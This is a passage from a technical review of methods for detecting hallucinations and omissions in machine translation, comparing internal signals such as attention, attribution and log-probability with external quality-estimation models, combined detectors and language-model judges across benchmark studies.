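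The same scores were somewhat useful for finding omissions. Wass-Combo averaged 71% at finding them among translations without hallucinations, not far behind the best method, a variant of ALTI+ that measures how much each source token was used. Similarly, in the August 2022 study, the detector that counted ignored source words was best at finding omissions.

### Attention and attribution

Dale's team drew the broader lesson that attention is not attribution. A source token's contribution to the decoder depends on both its attention weight and the vector that the weight multiplies. In NLLB, the vector for the end-of-sentence token is about a tenth the size of the others. If this token gets 75% of the attention and the other tokens share 25%, weight times size is 0.075 for the end-of-sentence token and 0.25 for the others combined, so it supplies less than a quarter of the total. Guerreiro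 had warned in August 2022 that attention might not show what the output depends on.

Their evidence was that ALTI+, an attribution method, scored 75% on translations where Wass-Combo scored 53%. This comparison is loose because the two detectors also measure different things. ALTI+ can show that the source as a whole had little influence on the translation, but Wass-Combo can detect only an odd distribution of attention within the source, because cross-attention over the source always sums to one.

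Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) made a tighter comparison in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*. They trained the same small classifier on the same kinds of features, computed once from attention and once by relevance propagation. Relevance propagation is an attribution method that passes the score of the model's prediction back through the network, dividing it among the inputs at each layer so that the total stays constant. The features describe how much the first and last source tokens contribute and how much the pattern of contributions changes from one output word to the next, which is very little in hallucinations.

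With relevance propagation, the classifier had an AUROC of 91.4% on German-English and 96.5% on English-Chinese. With attention, it had 70.1% and 68.6%. Attribution therefore added more than 20 points over attention when the features were otherwise alike, which supports Dale's argument better than his own comparison does. COMET-QE scored 82.4% and 89.4%. The translation model's own probability scored 37.7% and 49.8%, which is at or below chance and far worse than on HalOmi. The test texts were European legislation and TED talks, both unlike the models' training data. Xu and colleagues inspected the results and found low probabilities for faithful translations with rare words and high probabilities for hallucinations made of common words.

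They also found that the source's total contribution, as measured by ALTI+, was slightly higher in hallucinations they provoked by corrupting the input than in normal translations. Evidently, not every hallucination has the low total that detection with ALTI+ relies on.

### The "gray-area" label

Dale's team called Wass-Combo a "gray-area method" rather than a fully internal detector, because it needs a large collection of attention maps from good translations, which may be hard to get for a low-resource language.

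The original paper weakens this objection. Guerreiro and colleagues lost only about one point of AUROC when they stored attention maps from translations of any quality, so anyone with the model and some untranslated text can build the collection without a second model to judge the translations.

However, that result comes from German-English, where the great majority of translations are not hallucinations. If the model hallucinates often in a language, an unfiltered collection would contain many hallucinated patterns, so a new hallucination might look normal. The label has some justification in those cases, but it does not explain the failure on HalOmi, for which Dale's team built filtered collections of about 600,000 translations in every direction.

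### Detection across 100 directions

*Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) measured how often multilingual models hallucinate in more than 100 translation directions. The team had no human labels on that scale and had to rely on detectors, so their choice shows which signals they thought reliable. For detached hallucinations, they chose ALTI+ over Wass-Combo, which Guerreiro had proposed months earlier. They noted that ALTI+ had cleanly separated detached hallucinations in Dale's 2022 test, and argued that it reflects what the model does in any language.

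On M2M-100, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters, they flagged a translation if its source contribution fell within the lowest 0.02% of scores on high-resource text. They then discarded candidates that LaBSE or CometKiwi rated highly, using these external models to check the internal signal. To detect oscillatory hallucinations, they counted repeated four-word sequences.

These methods could not find detached hallucinations in ChatGPT, because OpenAI does not give users access to the model's inner workings. Guerreiro and colleagues left ChatGPT out of the main count, reasoning that using a different detector for one model could mislead. They could still count its repetitions and score the quality of its translations. They could also make small changes to the source, such as misspellings, and use a human reference to see whether a decent translation became a terrible one.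 But that test measures a sharp drop in quality, not whether the translation is detached from the source.

The three M2M-100 models had average hallucination rates of 11% to 15% when translating between English and low-resource languages, compared with less than 0.3% for mid-resource languages. Detached hallucinations also made up a larger share of the total for low-resource languages. Guerreiro and colleagues concluded that the models rely less on the source when they translate to or from these languages. SMaLL100, a small model distilled from the largest of the three, had higher source contributions and an average hallucination rate of 2.4%.

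The finding is plausible but partly circular, because ALTI+ was used both to find the hallucinations and as evidence of their cause. HalOmi, whose first version appeared after this study, also shows that LaBSE's scores are least reliable on low-resource languages, so the check against false alarms was probably weakest for the languages in which the method flagged the most translations.

### Why rankings differ between test sets

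Differences in language and translation model explain part of the disagreement. LaBSE performs worse on languages with less training data. Wass-Combo's performance fell on the same language pair, which suggests that the translation model caused the drop.

The ranking also depends on the kind of hallucination. The rule against repeated sequences removed most of the cases on which Wass-Combo had beaten Seq-Logprob by the widest margin in 2022. Dale's team also showed that provoked hallucinations give a different ranking from natural ones. They weakened the link between source and output by multiplying the output of NLLB's cross-attention layers by 0.3, and had the new translations annotated under the same rules. ALTI+ scored 83% on these and Seq-Logprob 72%, whereas on natural translations ALTI+ had scored 74% and Seq-Logprob 79%. ALTI+ measures the source's influence on the output, which this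 method reduces directly, so earlier studies that provoked their hallucinations may have favoured detectors of this kind.

The way researchers select sentences may also affect the ranking, although this is an inference from how they built the test sets, and none of these papers tests it. Suppose that two equally good detectors each raise 100 false alarms, on different sentences in a large collection. If a team selects the sentences that the first detector scores worst, all 100 of its false alarms enter the test set, along with few of the second detector's, which makes the first detector look worse. But hallucinations that the first detector misses are also less likely to enter the set, which hides some of its failures. Which effect is larger probably varies from set to set.

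Guerreiro and colleagues used Seq-Logprob and COMET-QE, among other detectors, to choose the German-English set. They did not use LaBSE, CometKiwi or Wass-Combo, which came later, and this may explain some of the lead those three have over Seq-Logprob. The HalOmi sentences were chosen with the help of Seq-Logprob, ALTI+, COMET-QE, LASER, LaBSE and XNLI, but not BLASER, so BLASER's lead may also be somewhat inflated. A quarter of the sentences in each HalOmi direction were chosen at random, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Wass-Combo wasn't used to choose the HalOmi sentences either, but it still came last.

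## 2024 to 2026: combined detectors and large language models

At the end of 2023, every detector still did badly on some type of hallucination or group of languages, so Himmi, Guerreiro and three co-authors combined several of them. They called their method STARE, for "simple detectors aggregation", and tested it on the German-English set and part of HalOmi.

### Adding the scores together

Adding the raw scores would make little sense, because the detectors use different scales. A cosine similarity never exceeds 1, while an average log-probability can easily reach −4. STARE first rescales each detector's score using the lowest and highest scores that the detector gave on a reference set of unlabelled translations. It then adds up the results:

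$$\text{STARE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{s_k - \min_k}{\max_k - \min_k},$$

where $K$ is the number of detectors, $s_k$ is detector $k$'s score for the new translation (with higher meaning more suspect), and $\min_k$ and $\max_k$ are its extremes on the reference set. Suppose one detector's scores run from 0.1 to 4.1 and another's from 0 to 0.8. A translation that scores 1.1 on the first and 0.6 on the second gets 0.25 + 0.75 = 1.

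The formula in the preprint multiplies each rescaled score by the raw score before adding, which brings back the differences in scale that the rescaling removes. This could also spoil the ranking. For example, if a detector uses negated similarities that run from −1 to 0, a good translation at −0.9 rescales to 0.1 and a hallucination at −0.1 rescales to 0.9, so both products are −0.09. The extra factor is probably a slip in the notation, since Himmi and colleagues introduce the rescaling to make the scores comparable.

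STARE needs no labels. For German-English, the reference set was 100,000 unlabelled translations, although performance improved little beyond about 1,000. HalOmi has no spare translations for a reference set, so the team used a random 10% of the benchmark, repeated this ten times and averaged the results.

They also tried taking the highest rescaled score instead of the sum. With all detectors, this gave an AUROC of 91.6% on German-English but only 80.7% on HalOmi. With only the internal detectors on HalOmi, it gave 67.7%, not much better than Wass-Combo's 64.8% alone, so Wass-Combo's uninformative high scores seem to have decided many cases. One bad detector can distort a maximum more easily than a sum. The same risk applies to Guerreiro's 2022 advice to flag a translation if either of two methods flags it.

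### What the combination gained

On HalOmi, Himmi and colleagues used only the ten high-resource directions. The table gives AUROC and then the false-positive rate at 90% recall.

| Detectors | German-English | HalOmi, high-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Seq-Logprob alone | 83.40% / 58.99% | 86.72% / 28.86% |
| LaBSE alone | 91.72% / 26.86% | 88.77% / 34.96% |
| STARE, internal only | 89.07% / 42.50% | 89.92% / 30.37% |
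| STARE, external only | 93.32% / 20.67% | 89.76% / 32.74% |
| STARE, all | 94.12% / 17.06% | 91.18% / 28.85% |

On German-English, LaBSE raises about 840 false alarms to catch 90% of the hallucinations, while the full combination of detectors raises about 530. A third of the combination's flags are correct, compared with a quarter of LaBSE's. The internal detectors account for part of the reduction in false alarms, since adding them to the external ones removes about 110.

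Himmi and colleagues list six detectors, but "All" seems to mean only five of them. Their figures for the full combination are identical to those for the best set of five, which leaves out COMET-QE, and their external-only figures are identical to those for CometKiwi and LaBSE alone. If they did drop COMET-QE, the weakest detector on this data, the method benefited somewhat from their knowledge of earlier results.

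On HalOmi, the full combination of Seq-Logprob and six other detectors has the highest AUROC, but it raises no fewer false alarms than Seq-Logprob alone when both are set to catch 90% of the hallucinations. Himmi and colleagues reported a six-point improvement in the false-positive rate, but they measured it against LaBSE, the best single detector by AUROC.

They also concluded that combined internal detectors can outperform external ones that require more compute. On HalOmi, the internal combination beats LaBSE by about one point of AUROC, but on German-English it is almost three points behind. The HalOmi comparison also left out CometKiwi and the strongest external model on that benchmark, BLASER 2.0-QE.

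The best combination of detectors differs between the two datasets. On German-English, the best pair is CometKiwi and LaBSE, both external, and the best third detector to add is Wass-Combo. On HalOmi, the best pair is LaBSE and the internal detector Seq-Logprob, with a false-positive rate of 27.5%, slightly lower than the full combination's. But Himmi and colleagues chose these combinations by their scores on the test data, so the figures are somewhat optimistic, and neither pair is a safe recommendation for a new translation system.

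The HalOmi figures probably include Dale's provoked translations as well as natural ones. Himmi and colleagues describe more than 3,000 sentences in the ten directions, nearly 35% of them hallucinations, but Huang and colleagues count only 2,865 examples in all 18 directions of the natural data. ALTI+ does unusually well on the provoked translations. It scored 82% in this test, compared with 78% on natural high-resource translations.

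The low-resource directions would have been a harder test. LaBSE is much less accurate there, and STARE gives every detector the same weight, so a poor detector could make the summed score less accurate.

### Translations by large language models

Most large language models are decoder-only. The instruction, source and translation form one sequence, covered by a single attention mechanism, so Wass-Combo has no separate cross-attention to measure. ALTI+, which was designed for encoder-decoder models, would need adapting. Seq-Logprob still works if the provider releases token probabilities, but providers of closed models may not. External detectors avoid these problems because they don't need access to the model's internals.

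Large language models also make different errors. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026), a paper on language models that add material while translating, cites Guerreiro's 2023 finding that such models' hallucinations are mostly translations into the wrong language, added text and failed attempts to translate. Added text is harder to detect than repetition because the translation often still matches part of the source.

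Some researchers have also widened the definition of hallucination. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) includes any translation that the source does not entail. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) includes any failure to follow the instruction to translate, and uses language models to check for untranslated passages and needless repetition. A wrong date would count as a hallucination under the first definition, and a phrase left in the original language would count under the second, but neither is enough under Guerreiro's. Detection scores from such studies are therefore not directly comparable with those on the German-English set.

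### Quality estimation trained on hallucinations

COMET-QE had failed in 2022, apparently in part because its training data included too few terrible translations. To address this, Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023) created some for *xCOMET*. They replaced correct translations with random sentences, or with unrelated ones that LaBSE rated as similar to the source, and made oscillations by repeating a phrase of two to four words up to ten times. xCOMET scores the whole sentence and marks the erroneous words, with a severity for each error. It works with or without a human reference.

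They tested it on the German-English set. These are the AUROC scores without a reference:

| Detector | All | Fully detached | Oscillatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XXL | 83.9% | 83.4% | 90.2% |
| xCOMET-XL | 88.5% | 92.4% | 94.4% |
| xCOMET-XXL | 90.2% | 95.9% | 86.6% |

CometKiwi-XXL is an enlarged CometKiwi with the same architecture as xCOMET. It scores below the 2022 version's 87.0% overall, so size alone did not help. xCOMET's largest gain is on fully detached hallucinations, as one would expect if the synthetic examples worked. The gain doesn't prove that they did, because xCOMET also learned to mark individual errors, and Guerreiro and Rei's team did not train a version without the synthetic hallucinations.

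Giving xCOMET-XXL a human reference lowered its overall AUROC from 90.2% to 89.0%. The team suspected that the metric relied too much on the reference, since a hallucination can share words with a correct translation by chance.

Even the best xCOMET score is below LaBSE's 91.7% on the same data. xCOMET-XXL has 10.7 billion parameters, about 140 times as many as the translation model whose output it evaluated, so using it only to detect hallucinations would be hard to justify. When the team inserted extra text into correct English translations, xCOMET-XXL flagged no error in 10.7% of those from Chinese and 7.4% of those from Hebrew.

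### Matching words between source and translation

Most external detectors give one score, which doesn't show whether a translation invents content or leaves some out. Huang and colleagues designed OTTAWA to tell these apart by matching words. It uses LaBSE to compute a vector for each word, then optimal transport to find the closest overall matching between source and translation. Wass-Combo also uses optimal transport, but applies it to the translation model's attention.

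Ordinary word aligners tend to match every word, so if "cat" is mistranslated as "dog", they pair the two. OTTAWA adds an empty "null" word at a fixed distance from all the others, usually the median distance between source words and translation words. A word with no good match can align with the null word instead. Many unmatched words in the translation suggest a hallucination, and many in the source suggest an omission.

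OTTAWA averaged 79% on HalOmi's hallucinations, the same as Seq-Logprob and four points behind BLASER 2.0-QE. It also averaged 79% on omissions, compared with 74% for BLASER and 56% for Seq-Logprob. The null word made a large difference. With the same LaBSE vectors, standard optimal transport scored 72% on hallucinations, and another aligner, SimAlign, scored only 51%.

OTTAWA's dependence on LaBSE shows in its results by language: it scored 91% on high-resource directions and 67% on low-resource ones. It was also worse than ALTI+ at identifying individual hallucinated words (70% against 78%), although it needs no access to the translation model.

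### Language models as judges

A language model can also judge a translation when asked directly. Benkirane, Gongas and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Translation Hallucination Detection for Low and High Resource Languages*, asked eight models whether translations from HalOmi contained hallucinations, using only the natural translations. They chose each model's prompt on the two German-English directions and tested on the other 16.

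The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, which measure how well yes-or-no answers agree with the human labels. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than guessing. On high-resource directions, Llama3-70B scored 0.63 and BLASER 2.0-QE 0.46. On low-resource directions, Claude Sonnet beat the other language models by about 0.03 on average but only roughly matched BLASER. Between Spanish and Yoruba, Claude Opus scored 0.28 and BLASER 0.11.

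Part of the gap may come from the measure. BLASER produces a continuous score, so it needed a threshold, which the team chose on German-English. That threshold may be wrong for Kashmiri, and BLASER did miss many hallucinations in low-resource languages. AUROC needs no threshold and might have shown a smaller difference.

Simply comparing sentence vectors for similarity also worked well, and it did better than asking a language model when the translations were from Arabic, Russian and Chinese into English. The study included no internal detector, so it doesn't show whether a language model judge adds anything to Seq-Logprob. The judges were also models from 2024, and current ones are much more capable.

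### Reading a language model's hidden states

Much of the recent work on internal signals uses small classifiers, or "probes", trained on a language model's hidden states, the vectors it computes at each layer. These detectors can do well on data like their training data. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, tested whether they also work on other kinds of data.

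Their main dataset, RAGTruth, covers question answering, summarisation and turning structured data into text, but not translation. Llama-2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its data-to-text responses, compared with about half of its responses for the other tasks. The team therefore built a deliberately naive classifier that flags every data-to-text response and nothing else, and it had an AUROC of 71.2%. The two versions of ReDeEP, a leading detector based on the model's internal workings, had AUROCs of 73.3% and 74.6%.

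They then trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. A simple probe fell from 79.5% to 51.4%, and the other detectors scored between 48% and 55%. ReDeEP has few trained parts but several settings to tune, and those settings did not transfer either. On a third dataset, Dolly, it scored 62% with settings tuned on Dolly and 50% with settings from RAGTruth.

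The same problem can arise in translation. In HalOmi, hallucinations appear in at most about 21% of the translations in any high-resource test direction, but in 72% of those from Manipuri into English. A probe trained on all languages together could therefore score well just by recognising Manipuri. Dale's team avoided this by scoring each direction separately. Seq-Logprob is less vulnerable because it has no trained component, although using a single threshold for all languages would still cause problems.

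*MultiHaluDet* (2026) reports more favourable results for a detector that combines hidden states from every layer of Llama-2-7B or Mistral-7B. The detector performed well across languages without separate training for each. However, the tests used translated versions of question-answering and similar benchmarks, and changing the language of familiar material is a milder test than changing the dataset. None of the tests involved detecting bad translations.

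### A hybrid detector for Sinhala

Obeysekara and Jayatilleke's *Fact over Fiction* (October 2026) is the most direct recent test of a hybrid detector for translation. It combines three signals for translations from Sinhala into English: a purpose-trained detector, the translation model's log-probability and LaBSE. The trained detector reads the source and the translation, and labels each word of the translation as hallucinated or not.

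No labelled Sinhala hallucinations existed, so the researchers made their own by corrupting correct English translations. They swapped names, changed numbers, replaced words with antonyms, exchanged subjects and objects, or had a model rewrite the sentence with a lot of randomness. Many examples combined two of these changes. On 3,017 test sentences, the trained detector had an AUROC of 97.2%, LaBSE 88.2% and log-probability 88.0%. Combining the scores with weights tuned on separate data (0.9 for the detector, 0.1 for LaBSE and zero for log-probability) raised the AUROC to 97.9%.

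This result does not show that the internal signal is useless. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke did not have NLLB translate the Sinhala, but used it to compute the probability of English text that they supplied. The score therefore measures how improbable an edited sentence is under the model, whereas a natural hallucination is text that the model itself generated as a likely translation. They also summed the log-probabilities instead of averaging them, which makes long sentences look more suspect. The trained detector, meanwhile, had learned from the same kinds of corruption that appeared in the test.

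About two thirds of the corrupted sentences started with a small edit, such as a different name or an antonym. Guerreiro's definition would class most of these as ordinary errors rather than hallucinations, and LaBSE is poorly suited to finding a single wrong word. A version of the detector without access to the Sinhala still reached 85.0%, so the edits left traces in the English. The full detector did use the source, though, since it flagged every correct translation paired with the wrong Sinhala sentence but only 4.5% of those paired with the right one.

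They also ran the detector on natural output from eight translation systems, and it flagged between 51 and 433 of each system's 1,485 translations. Its scores correlated only weakly with log-probability, from −0.10 for the smaller NLLB model to −0.44 for a much weaker system, so the two signals often point to different sentences. Nobody has labelled these translations, so it is unclear which signal is right where they differ. None of these studies from 2025 and 2026 compares internal and external signals on natural translations with human labels.
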